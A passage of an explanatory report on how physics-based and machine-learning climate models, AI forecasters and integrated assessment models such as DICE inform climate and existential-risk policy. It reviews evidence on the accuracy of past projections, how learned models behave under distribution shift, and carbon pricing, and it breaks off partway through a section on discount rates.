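# Using advanced computers and AI in long-term decisions on climate and existential risk: what they improve and what new dangers they bring

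## Why climate and existential-risk decisions are hard, and where computers enter

Governments and international bodies use computers to help make decisions about dangers that unfold over decades. Climate change is the oldest case. Researchers published the first computed time series of future warming in the early 1970s, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has included such projections in its reports since 1990. AI systems are now used alongside physical models. Some simulate the climate, some estimate the probability of political events, and some answer officials' questions in ordinary language. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) cites a UK Cabinet Office report in which 37% of government departments were using AI and a similar share were piloting or planning it. The same tools are also relevant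 to rarer dangers, including engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI itself.

### What sets these decisions apart

Many public decisions produce quick feedback. Pérez-Ortiz describes a programme in the Australian state of Victoria that monitors symptoms across hospitals. Within four months, it had helped officials find and address six public health problems. The effect of an emissions cut takes longer to detect because natural swings in temperature hide it for years, and most of the benefit goes to people who are now children or not yet born. A decision that led to extinction would provide no feedback, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

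Some errors are also irreversible. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) warned in October 2026 that every additional fraction of a degree above 1.5 °C raises the risk of irreversible change in ice sheets, permafrost, ocean circulation and corals, according to the summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Repealing a failed policy would not undo such changes, so trial and error works badly here.

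Experts also disagree about things that more data may not settle. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* describes deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. An insurer pricing house fires faces ordinary uncertainty, because it does not know which house will burn but has long records of how many do. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) treats climate damages as deeply uncertain, because nobody knows the probabilities, the exact chain of cause and effect, or even the range and timing of the outcomes. A faster computer can run a given model more often, but this does not determine how much weight a person born in 2150 should get.

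Climate decisions are also hard because countries can free-ride, enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to its cost. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) shows how much this matters for climate policy. Suppose one more tonne of CO2 does γ dollars of damage worldwide, and a country with a share θ of world output suffers the same share of the damage. A government that counts only its own losses will price carbon at θγ, although the efficient price is γ. The world average price, weighted by the size of each economy, is then γ times the sum of the squared shares. With ten equal countries, that sum is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so the average price is a tenth of the efficient price. For real economies the sum is about 0.12, and a more detailed model with 12 regions gives an average price that is 11% of the efficient price.

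The calculation assumes that governments maximise national welfare, and it leaves out ideology and short-sightedness. Nordhaus still thought it a fair first approximation of international climate policy as of 2015. Voluntary coalitions barely help in this model. Each new member raises the common carbon price, which increases the gain from leaving, so only coalitions of two or three members are stable. Ten equal countries would form pairs and reach a fifth of the efficient price. Free-riding also occurs across time, because the present generation enjoys the consumption that emissions allow, while later generations bear the damage and have no way to bargain over it.

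### Existential risk, and whether climate change is one

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, his 2013 paper, distinguished four classes: extinction; permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity; flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches it in an irremediably bad form; and the later ruin of good prospects. A disaster could kill billions of people without being existential if the survivors recovered. Bostrom expected most of the danger to come from new technology. Humans have lived with asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, but they have no record of surviving advanced biotechnology or machine intelligence.

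Climate change is a contested member of this group. Kemp and colleagues call something an extinction threat if it is a plausible and significant contributor to total extinction risk, which is a weaker requirement than being able to kill everyone by itself. They argue that climate change could qualify if high warming, which they set at 3 °C or more by 2100, met societies fragile enough for damage to spread. They describe several routes:

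- Warming could push one part of the Earth system past a threshold and make the next threshold easier to cross.
- It could set off wars or help diseases spread.
- Shortages of food and water, lost land and economic damage could add up until many states failed at once.
- A damaged climate could leave humanity unable to recover from some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

In the four top maize-producing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. The IPCC's figures also imply an 18% chance that doubling CO2 would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5 °C. These numbers support the paper's call to study the worst cases, but they don't estimate the chance of extinction.

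The main published reply, also in 2022, was *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, by Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie. They agreed that researchers should study catastrophe but thought existing research already dwelt on it. They consider one emissions path in the *Climate Endgame* analysis implausible because it assumes a coal-heavy world with no climate policy in 2100. The high-end path they find more plausible brings 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, with projected damages of roughly 2% to 15% of world output. They added that alarm can also harm people, citing the overpopulation scares of the 1960s and 1970s, which contributed to programmes of forced sterilisation and abortion. In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues answered that counting how often high-emission scenarios appear in IPCC reports is a poor measure of how well researchers have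 studied catastrophe. The two sides disagree less about the likely temperature than their tone suggests. UNEP's 2026 figure for current policies is 2.8 °C by 2100, but warming would pass the 3 °C line if the climate is somewhat more sensitive than the best estimate.

Other writers put the risk of extinction very low. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review *Extinction of the human species* reports that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill both judge the direct risk from climate change to be very low. The researcher John Halstead concludes that the likelihood is negligible, according to the *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, but MacAskill drew on Halstead's work, so their conclusions are not fully independent. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its *Climate change problem profile*, guesses that climate change's indirect contribution to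 other existential risks is at most about 1 in 1,000.

Hardly any researchers in this dispute think that heat alone would kill everyone. They disagree about the indirect routes through war, hunger and failed recovery. Deep uncertainty is worst there, and a figure such as 1 in 1,000 is closer to a considered guess than to a measurement. Kemp (2023) goes further and says that "Is climate change an existential threat?" is not a sensible question. That seems right for someone choosing a policy, at least when the question is put in yes-or-no form. It is more useful to ask how much warming adds to the other dangers.

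### Four kinds of machine help, and three links

The oldest kind of computer help is physical simulation. A physics-based climate model uses equations for air, water, heat and radiation to calculate temperatures, rainfall and other conditions from a given path of future emissions or greenhouse-gas concentrations. Learned climate models, which work from patterns in data, now do part of this job much faster. To compare policies, economists use integrated assessment models, which join a simple economy to a simple climate. These can estimate, for example, what a carbon tax would cost and how much damage it would avoid. Event forecasting estimates the probability that something will happen by a given date, such as a parliament ratifying a treaty by June, and AI forecasters now do this alongside people. The newest kind of help is the large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts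 of text that answers questions and can use tools such as search. Officials can use one as an adviser, and negotiators can use one as a mediator to draft wording both sides might accept.

All four can improve a decision only if the information is more accurate than what the decision-maker had before, it changes the choice, and somebody carries the choice out. A better flood map doesn't help a town council that would have built the flood wall anyway, or one that votes for the wall but never funds it.

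Mehryar and co-authors reviewed the use of AI in adapting to climate change and found a large emphasis on assessing risks, especially hazards and exposure to them. They found few new tools for setting priorities or putting measures into practice, tasks that are subjective and depend on local context.

### Fifty years of accurate projections

Climate science is an unusually good test of what accuracy alone achieves, because its early projections are now old enough to check. In 2020, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues published *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, which scored 17 projections of global temperature dating from 1970 to the IPCC's 2001 report. They compared each projection with five observational records, from the time it was published until 2017 at the latest. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed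 warming included zero. Ten of the 17 passed on warming over time, while four projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection can miss for two reasons, however. The physics may be wrong, or the physics may be right and the modeller may have assumed the wrong emissions, which depend on economies, technology and politics. The team therefore ran a second test on the amount of warming per unit of forcing. Forcing is the change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other drivers cause. The formula is

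implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

where ΔT is the warming, ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of CO2, fixed at 3.7. TCR stands for transient climate response, roughly the warming by the time CO2 has doubled. A model that warms by 0.5 °C while forcing grows by 1 watt per square metre scores 1.85 °C, whether its authors assumed fast or slow growth in emissions. On this measure 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations.

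The result has limits. Several models from the 1970s got the temperature right because their errors cancelled. They ignored the oceans' slow uptake of heat, which made the modelled climate warm too readily, and they left out everything except CO2, which made the forcing too low. The test also covers only the global average temperature, so it does not show whether projections of local rainfall are reliable. The team left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of the main count because a decade of data was too little to judge it, which illustrates how long it takes to check a projection. Even so, a minister who trusted these projections in 1990 would have had sound information about how the planet responds to greenhouse gases.

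Emissions have not begun a sustained fall. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts total CO2 emissions at a record 43.3 billion tonnes for the year, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. The decrease in its title is a projected 0.4% dip in fossil-fuel emissions, due in large part to an oil shock after the conflict in Iran. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from −1.5% to +0.6%, so even fossil-fuel emissions may rise slightly. Growth in total emissions has slowed, from 1.7% a year in the decade before 2016 to 0.3% a year since. UNEP calculates that the lowest path still open, which overshoots 1.5 °C and then returns to it, requires a 45% cut by 2035 relative to 2025. Countries' new pledges would deliver a cut of 11% to 15% if carried out in full.

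This doesn't prove that the projections were useless, since nobody can observe a world without them. Emissions growth has slowed, and UNEP cites evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. But solar and wind power spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, so climate models deserve credit for at most part of the slowdown. Half a century of good physics has coincided with no more than slower growth in emissions, and the second and third links were the weak ones.

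### What people expect from AI

Optimists think AI can strengthen all three links. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) draws on expert discussions and an AI-supported overview of more than 8,500 publications. It concludes that AI can speed up sustainability research and sharpen decisions if its users manage its environmental footprint, its biases and unequal access to it. Google DeepMind paid for the workshop and research assistance, and two of the co-authors work there. Pérez-Ortiz sees a use for AI at every stage of policymaking, supporting human judgement rather than replacing it, because it lets officials explore many possible futures instead of planning for a single predicted one. Some people add that society should speed up protective tools in particular, so that defences are ready before the dangers arrive.

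Sceptics reply that a lack of information was never the main obstacle. In Nordhaus's formula, a better model improves the estimate of γ, the global damage, but does not change θ, each country's share of it, so ten equal countries acting alone still stop at a tenth of the efficient price. AI also has the least to offer on the risks with the highest stakes. Extinction would take events that are extremely rare or have no precedent, which leaves little data to learn from, and Mehryar and co-authors list long-term change, evolving policies and human behaviour among the things that are hard to simulate. Pérez-Ortiz warns that a forecast can help to bring about the outcome it predicts by moving markets or public opinion. AI also uses electricity and is itself a possible cause of catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes: more destructive warfare, dangerous technologies that advance faster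 than anyone can govern them, and loss of control over a highly capable system.

### The steps of a decision

How much of each position survives depends on where in a decision the machine is at work. Real governments loop back and revise, but the work has a natural order:

1. Project the climate under different paths of emissions.
2. Compare policies by what they cost and the damage they avoid.
3. Forecast the near-term events on which the policy depends.
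4. Estimate what the policy would itself cause, and how likely the rare catastrophes are.
5. Reach an agreement with other countries, and keep it.
6. Decide how far to trust the machine's advice.
7. Settle who controls the systems and who answers for the decision.
8. Count the emissions and dangers that AI adds, and set them against the gains.

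## Projecting the climate with physics and with machine learning

Past projections of global temperature give some reason to trust physics-based climate models. It is harder to know when to trust machine-learning models, because they are trained on past weather or simulations, while long-term decisions depend on a future climate that nobody has measured.

### Stepping the air and the ocean forward

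A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores a few numbers for each one, such as temperature, humidity and wind. At every time step, the program calculates how much air, heat and water moves between neighbouring boxes and how much radiation each box absorbs and emits, then updates the numbers. *ACE2-SOM* (Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues, 2024) used a version of SHiELD, a model from a US government laboratory, with boxes about 100 km wide in 79 layers.

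Full ocean models work in the same way and also compute currents. Clark and colleagues used a simpler "slab" ocean, a single well-mixed layer of water, which shows the logic in one equation:

ρ × C × h × (change in T per second) = F + Q

T is the water temperature, h is the depth of the layer, and ρ and C are the density and heat capacity of water (1,000 kg per cubic metre and 4,000 joules per kg per degree). F is the net energy entering from above, in watts per square metre, and Q is the heat that currents bring in. Suppose the layer is 50 metres deep and gains 4 watts per square metre more than it loses. Warming it by 1 °C takes 200 million joules per square metre, so the water warms by about 0.0004 °C in six hours, or about 0.6 °C in a year if the rate stayed the same. Warmer water gives off more heat, so F shrinks and the warming levels off. The equation holds for an ocean warmer than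 any on record, which is the main reason to trust physics outside the range of past data.

Thunderstorms and most clouds are smaller than a climate model's grid boxes, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas, which are a well-known source of error. *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections* (Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari, 2026) notes that models with boxes 1 to 2 degrees wide (roughly 100 to 200 km) rely heavily on such formulas for rain, which contributes to their errors in extreme rainfall.

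Smaller boxes would help, but they take much more computing. SHiELD used about 300 watt-hours of electricity per simulated year on a 400 km grid and 8,250 on a 100 km grid, more than 27 times as much. A quarter of the spacing means sixteen times as many columns of air, and the time steps usually have to be shorter too. On the finer grid the model simulated 11.4 years a day, so a century took about nine days.

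### What more runs would buy

Climate models need so much computing that a modelling centre can run only a limited number of emission paths, repeat runs and fine-grid experiments, as Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*. A government comparing twenty policies may have projections for only a few standard paths, none matching its policies. Repeat runs from slightly different starting weather separate the effect of emissions from chance. Finer grids resolve more of the coasts and mountains that shape local weather.

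Estimating how often rare extremes occur takes the most computing. A flood that happens once in 50 years on average will occur about twice in a 100-year simulation. The random error in a count of n independent events is roughly √n, so an estimate based on two floods has an error of about 70%. Reducing the error to 10% requires 100 floods, or 5,000 simulated years. At SHiELD's speed on the finer grid, simulating that many years for one level of warming would take more than a year of continuous computing.

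### Three ways to learn a climate

Some machine-learning models replace the physics completely. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2), is a neural network with 450 million adjustable numbers. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the input for the next one. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions come close to reference data, usually from ERA5, a reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a weather model. ACE2 simulates the weather itself, unlike the much simpler stand-ins inside policy models.

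DLESyM, from the University of Washington and NVIDIA, follows the same plan, with one network for the air and another for the ocean. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported in 2025 that it can simulate 1,000 years in less than 12 hours of computing. The model does not account for human-caused warming, so all 1,000 years have today's climate.

Hybrid models keep part of the physics. Google's NeuralGCM, for example, solves equations for large-scale air movement and uses a neural network for clouds, rain and radiation, which conventional models approximate with formulas.

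Generative models such as NVIDIA's cBottle produce each weather map separately instead of stepping forward in time. Given the sea temperatures, cBottle starts from random noise and gradually removes it until a plausible map remains. Errors cannot build up from one map to the next, but nothing guarantees that one map could physically turn into the following one. For the 2026 comparison described below, NVIDIA's team linked the noise behind successive maps so that the weather changed smoothly, but acknowledged that this would not produce correct atmospheric motion.

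ACE2-SOM, a version of ACE2 joined to the slab ocean, ran about 1,500 simulated years a day, using 11.2 watt-hours per simulated year. It was roughly 100 times faster and 700 times more energy-efficient than SHiELD on the 100 km grid. At that speed, the 5,000 years needed for the flood estimate would take three or four days.

Training the learned model, however, took about 280,000 watt-hours, and generating the 120 years of SHiELD output used for training took about 990,000 more. On those figures, the learned model starts to save energy only after about 150 simulated years, so it is much better suited to simulating thousands of years than to a single century-long projection.

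### Good weather forecasts, doubtful climates

Learned models have done very well at forecasting hurricanes. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported that in the 2026 season up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than any other publicly available model in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. Its five-day track forecasts beat the US National Hurricane Center's official ones by as much as 30%, and its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the center's. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reported that in October the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana. In tests on cyclones from 2023 to 2025, DeepMind's system gave an average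 of a day or more of extra lead time over leading operational models, according to the abstract of its *Nature* paper, as reprinted by the website Human Progress.

Frequent scoring helps to explain this progress. Every storm tests the forecast within days, so faults show up quickly, whereas a projection for 2080 can't be scored until 2080. Lowry describes a fault in the European weather centre's AI model, which predicted storm tracks well in 2025 but was worse at predicting storm strength than a simple historical average. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the error in strength to a third of its previous size when its developers tested it on the 2025 storms.

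The other difference is distribution shift. The storms of 2026 formed in a climate close to the one in the training data, and a world 3 °C warmer than the pre-industrial climate would not. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, measured the shift that has already happened. They split the ERA5 record from 1979 to 2025 into five periods and compared each later period with the first, using temperature, rainfall, water vapour and a measure of air pressure. Their main yardstick was the energy distance:

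ED = 2 × E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

X and X′ are random draws from one period, Y and Y′ are random draws from another, and E stands for the average. If the two periods have the same climate, draws from different periods differ on average no more than draws from the same period, and the distance is zero. The evidence that the climates differed was stronger for periods further apart.

Weather models that learn from past data can produce forecasts that are too cold for today's climate. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) tested two such models, NVIDIA's FourCastNet and Huawei's Pangu, on northern winters from December 2020 to February 2025. Their training data ended in 2015 and 2017, respectively. Their forecasts of land temperature two days ahead were on average 0.35 °C and 0.26 °C too cold, and most closely resembled temperatures from 15 to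 20 years earlier. The errors were larger on the hottest days, which matter most for heat warnings. The hottest tenth of FourCastNet's nine-day forecasts were 0.91 °C too cold. Repeating the temperature from nine days earlier is useless for predicting a particular day, but it matched the current average climate more closely than either model did.

Landsberg and Barnes also tested ACE2, which receives the CO2 concentration as an input, by having it simulate 1996 to 2010, years that its developers had left out of training. Its winter temperatures over land were 0.35 °C too low and again lagged by 15 to 20 years, or about 30 in the eastern United States. This result is more worrying than the first because ACE2 was trained on both colder and warmer years, from 1940–1995 and most years after 2010, so it did not have to extrapolate. Its output still drifted towards the average training climate,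 that of about 1975. Its summer errors were smaller.

### Eight learned models on the same test

*AIMIP Phase 1* put eight learned models from six groups through the same set of experiments. The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) follows, in name and methods, the comparisons that climate scientists have long run for physics-based models. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), who include developers of the competing models, required each learned component to train only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 and kept 2015–2024 for testing. One model, DLESyM, broke this rule by training on data up to mid-2016, which may have helped it a little.

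Each model ran five simulations of the atmosphere from late 1978 to 2024. The organisers supplied the observed sea temperatures and sea ice, and the models simulated conditions in the air and on land. This makes the test easier than a real projection, which must also predict the ocean's warming. Oceans cover about 70% of the planet, so the inputs already contained much of the warming.

The organisers withheld CO2 concentrations because CO2 has risen so steadily that a network can use it to identify the date and learn, for example, that a certain concentration goes with a particular El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific). An earlier version of ACE2 that received CO2 had reproduced the historical warming, but the new version did not, and Henn and colleagues think the missing CO2 is the likely reason. Including CO2 in such models therefore risks memorisation, but excluding it removes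 the main cause of the warming trend from their inputs.

The learned models reproduced average climate well. Most had smaller biases than GFDL-CM4, the physics-based model chosen for comparison, and most also had slightly smaller errors in how the atmosphere responds to El Niño. But they had an advantage because they had trained on ERA5, which was also the reference for measuring errors, while nobody had tuned GFDL-CM4 to it directly. The GFDL-CM4 runs also end in 2014, so there is no physics-based score for the test decade, when the learned models' errors tended to grow. Most learned models made day-to-day weather vary too little, typically by 2% to 10%, although rainfall usually varied too much.

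The models did less well on warming. Most understated the warming trends somewhat, even in the years they had trained on, and three fell clearly below the observed temperatures after 2014. The last experiment raised all sea temperatures by 2 °C and then by 4 °C. There are no observations to check these results against, but it is well understood that land should warm more than the sea because its surface is drier. GFDL-CM4, which had results only for the 4 °C case, showed this pattern.

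| Model | Design | Warming in 2015–2024 | Land when the sea is 2 or 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (two versions) | Hybrid | Closer to observed | Warms more than the sea, close to GFDL-CM4 |
| DLESyM | Full replacement | Closer to observed | Warms more than the sea, close to GFDL-CM4 |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Full replacement | Closer to observed | Warms, without the extra warming |
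| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Full replacement | Too weak | Cools in places, implausibly |
| cBottle-1.3 | Generator | Too weak | Cools in places, implausibly |
| MD-1.5 | Generator that steps month by month | Too weak | Cools in places, implausibly |

The three models that simulated cooling over land also underestimated recent warming. With so few models this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that a model's simulating too little warming over the historical period is a warning sign. A planner who used one of them for a heatwave plan would have got the direction of change wrong in some places.

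It isn't clear why some models passed. One possible reason is the values that developers enter for "sea temperature" over land. The DLESyM team warmed those values along with the ocean, which may have helped the model warm the land. But ACE2.1-ERA5 needed no such values and still cooled the land, so Henn and colleagues doubt that this explains the pattern.

Another possible explanation is NeuralGCM's built-in physics. *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models* (2025) compared ACE2, NeuralGCM and cBottle with AM4, a physics-based model, in simulations with oceans 2 °C warmer. NeuralGCM reproduced the extra warming over land and the strong warming high above the tropics. ACE2 warmed some land and cooled other land, and cBottle warmed the land too little. The paper suggests that NeuralGCM's equations for air movement may be the reason, though its training method also differed.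 DLESyM passed without such equations, so they aren't essential.

All three learned models in that study did unexpectedly well on rainfall, increasing it globally by roughly 3% per degree of warming, much like AM4. Warm air can hold more water vapour than cold air, and the weather record already contains plenty of both, so a network can learn this relationship from today's climate. But cBottle had a fault in its energy balance that a map of surface temperatures would not reveal. Its warmer planet took in more energy than it gave off, and would have kept heating without limit if the ocean had been free to respond.

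### Learning from simulated warming

One remedy is to train on simulations of warmer climates. Clark and colleagues ran SHiELD with CO2 at one, two and four times its 1997 level to train ACE2-SOM, and at three times that level to test it. On this unseen climate, ACE2-SOM's errors in rainfall and average surface temperature were 70% and 74% smaller than those of SHiELD on the low-compute 400 km grid. ACE2-SOM also warmed the land more than the sea, which ACE2 had failed to do after training on historical data alone.

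However, tripled CO2 lies between two levels that the network had learned, and every climate in that test had already settled, whereas real climates are always catching up with rising CO2. When Clark and colleagues raised CO2 by 2% a year for about 70 years, the network's surface temperature and rainfall followed SHiELD closely, but its stratospheric temperature and moisture made sudden, unphysical jumps. When they quadrupled CO2 overnight, the simulated atmosphere quickly reached its final state without taking in the energy needed for that warming. They suspect that the network had mainly learned which climate goes with which CO2 level, rather than how one state leads to the next. Someone deciding how soon to raise a sea wall needs to know the speed of change as much as the end point.

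ACE2-SOM can be no better than SHiELD because it was trained only on SHiELD's simulations. Those simulations also held sea ice fixed, which removes a process that amplifies warming near the poles.

Bouabid and colleagues tried to get around the first limit by training in two stages. They trained their generator on a coarse physics-based model's simulations of past and future climates, and then briefly on data for 1950–2015 to correct its rainfall. There are no rainfall records from a warmer future, so they first tested the method using a high-resolution model's output in place of observations. They gave the generator one simulated history from that model and checked whether it could match the model's rainfall in 2080–2100, when the simulated world was more than 3 °C warmer than in its historical period.

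It largely succeeded. In the coarse model, the wettest day of the year in the tropics became 3% wetter per degree of warming, compared with 6.6% in the high-resolution model and 7.7% in the corrected generator. The regional pattern of change still came mostly from the coarse model, so choosing a poor coarse model would distort local projections.

They then repeated the second stage with ERA5. The resulting generator projects that extreme rainfall that used to occur over land once in 10 years will occur twice as often at 2 °C of warming, and that 50-year events will occur four times as often at 3 °C. These figures often lie at or above the top of the range from existing climate models. They may be right, or the generator may be too sensitive, and Bouabid and colleagues say the results do not yet justify trusting the projections. The method can produce a large volume of simulated weather quickly.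 The generator makes one day of global weather in about a tenth of a second, so 5,000 years take about two days on a single chip. Its errors at individual grid cells reach about 10%, which makes it more suitable for regional estimates than for designing one town's drains.

### Judging a learned projection

Someone who receives a learned projection can check it in this order:

1. Find out what the model learned from. If it learned only from historical weather, its training data contain almost nothing warmer than today, and AIMIP suggests that it may well understate warming. If it learned from simulations, ask how warm they got and which physics-based model produced them.

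2. Check that the test data were new to it. Archives of climate simulations usually include future emission paths, so a model may have trained on the very path that later serves as its test. Agana Navarro and colleagues avoided this by training three models only on simulations of 1850–2014. Temperature errors stayed fairly stable on future paths, but the rainfall error of the most accurate model rose by up to 8.44%. All three were much less accurate than leading models even before the shift, so this shows the direction of the problem better than its size.

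3. Look for a test on unseen warming, and read beyond the average error. Land should warm more than the sea, and the energy going in should match the heating that comes out. A test with gradually rising CO2 says more about the coming decades than one with a settled climate.

4. See whether anyone has tried it on a past climate. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained a learned ocean model on a simulated pre-industrial climate and then gave it the surface conditions of 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently over the year. Compared with a physics-based simulation of that period, it got the large-scale patterns near the surface right but made the changes too small, and it missed the slow changes in the deep ocean. A lower average error during training did not guarantee a better response.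 Such a test is milder than future warming, because hardly any of the values fall outside the training range.

5. If no such tests exist, ask for a seasonal one, which needs no new data. The developer trains the model on winter and tests it on summer, then divides its error by that of a model trained on summer. A ratio of 1 means that the shift did no harm. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues checked this shortcut with up to 200 small networks, and in three of four regions those that coped better with a change of season also coped better with 40 years of climate change. They then tested seven designs for the learned parts of hybrid models, and the errors generally grew as the shift did.

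A projection that fails these checks may still be useful for questions about the present climate, such as the odds of a flood in the next few years. Physics isn't necessarily more accurate for those questions. In the seasonal tests, a simple physical formula for radiation with 38 adjustable numbers was the most robust to a change of season but the least accurate under familiar conditions. A network with separate parts for clear and cloudy skies ranked in between on both measures, which is one reason to expect better hybrids.

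The reasons to use a physics-based model instead of a learned one are strongest when the question concerns a climate warmer than any in the training data, the speed of change, or the deep ocean. A planning agency can also use both, searching thousands of cases with the learned model and then rerunning the handful that would change its decision with the physics-based one. If the two give different answers about something as basic as whether the land warms, the agency should rely on the physics-based model. For extreme rain in West Africa, the physics-based models themselves give substantially different results, and a faster copy of one of them won't resolve those differences, so the agency has to plan for the whole range.

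## Comparing climate policies by cost and damage

A climate projection shows how much warming to expect from a path of emissions. Governments also need a model of the economy to judge whether a different path would be worth its cost.

An early and famous attempt was World3, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for *The Limits to Growth* (1972). It linked population, food, industry, natural resources and pollution, and in its standard run population and industry collapsed before 2100. Economists objected that it left out prices. *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015) explains that as a metal or fuel runs short, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes. Real prices of most resources fell over the next four decades. Pindyck thinks such models won trust partly because they needed a computer. The objection is weaker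 for pollution, since nobody pays for emitting a tonne of CO2 unless a government makes them. Later models try to calculate how much emitters should pay.

### From output to a carbon price

Nordhaus has been developing DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy) since about 1990. It is the most widely used integrated assessment model, and the US and other governments have drawn on it to estimate the harm that a tonne of CO2 does. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* (2020) describes the choice at its centre: society can consume its income, invest it in production or spend it on cutting emissions. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, set out the 2023 version, which starts with world output:

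Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

A is productivity, K is capital and L is labour. Ω is the share of output lost to climate damage, and Λ is the share spent on cutting emissions. Production causes emissions:

E = (σ × Y + land-use emissions) × (1 − μ)

Y is output, σ is the CO2 released per dollar of output, and μ is the share of emissions that policy avoids. Even without climate policy, σ falls by 1.5% a year at first. A small climate model then turns emissions into concentrations, and concentrations into forcing. For CO2 the forcing is

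F = 3.93 × log₂(M / M₁₇₆₅)

where M is the amount of CO2 in the air and M₁₇₆₅ is the pre-industrial amount. Doubling CO2 adds 3.93 watts per square metre, which eventually warms the planet by 3 °C. Part of that warming arrives within a few years and the rest over centuries.

Damage rises with the square of the warming T:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

This gives 3.1% of output at 3 °C and 7% at 4.5 °C. The 3.1% has three parts: 1.6% from a survey of damage studies, 1% from a study of tipping points, and 0.5% that Barrage and Nordhaus added by judgement for harms the studies leave out. Cutting emissions also has a cost:

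Λ = θ × μ^2.6

In the DICE model, avoiding all emissions in 2020 would have cost about 10.9% of output (θ = 0.109). Avoiding half would have cost only about 1.8%, because the cheapest cuts come first. The modellers assume that the cost of avoiding all emissions falls to 2.7% of output by 2100 (θ = 0.027), which is one reason why the best path in DICE leaves many cuts until later.

The last equation adds up welfare over time:

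W = sum over all periods of L × [c^(1 − η) / (1 − η)] × Π

L is population, c is consumption per person, and η sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Π is the discount factor, which gives later periods less weight. A solver adjusts savings and emissions cuts in every five-year period until no change raises W. In the earlier working paper, *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2023), Barrage and Nordhaus report that 11 scenarios covering 500 years took 12 seconds on a good PC.

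*Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* (2020) points out that the solver has perfect foresight. It sets this decade's emissions cuts using complete information about what mitigation and warming will cost in later decades, which no government has.

An efficient carbon tax would equal the social cost of carbon, which is the discounted value of the consumption lost by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Any cut in emissions that costs less than this is worth making. In DICE-2023, the social cost for 2020 is $66 a tonne under current policies and $50 on the optimal path, where each extra tonne does less harm because there is less warming. The actual world average carbon price was about $6 a tonne.

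| Policy in DICE-2023 | Emissions avoided in 2050 | Carbon price in 2050 | Warming by 2100 | Damage in 2100, share of output | Gain over current policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 10% | about $12 | 3.6 °C | 4.4% | – |
| Paris pledges, extended | 27% | $63 | about 3 °C | 3.1% | $85 trillion |
| Highest welfare | 39% | $115 | 2.6 °C | 2.3% | $120 trillion |
| Limit of 2 °C | 55% | $200 | 2 °C | 1.4% | $107 trillion |

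The gains are increases in the present value of all future consumption, which totals about $6,500 trillion. Holding warming to 2 °C therefore scores less than 0.2% below the supposed optimum of 2.6 °C, a difference so small that changing almost any assumption could reverse it. The comparison with current policies is also uncertain. In DICE, they lead to 3.6 °C of warming, well above the 2.8 °C that UNEP projects. If UNEP is right, there is less damage left to avoid. The estimates for all the policies also assume that every country takes part and charges the same carbon price.

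DICE treats the world as one economy, so it can't show how the costs of climate policy and the damage from warming are divided among regions. RICE, its regional version, runs the same kind of calculation for 12 regions, and a successor called RICE50+ covers 57.

### The discount rate

Suppose that warming will cause $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. At a discount rate r, its value today is

$1 trillion / (1 + r)^100

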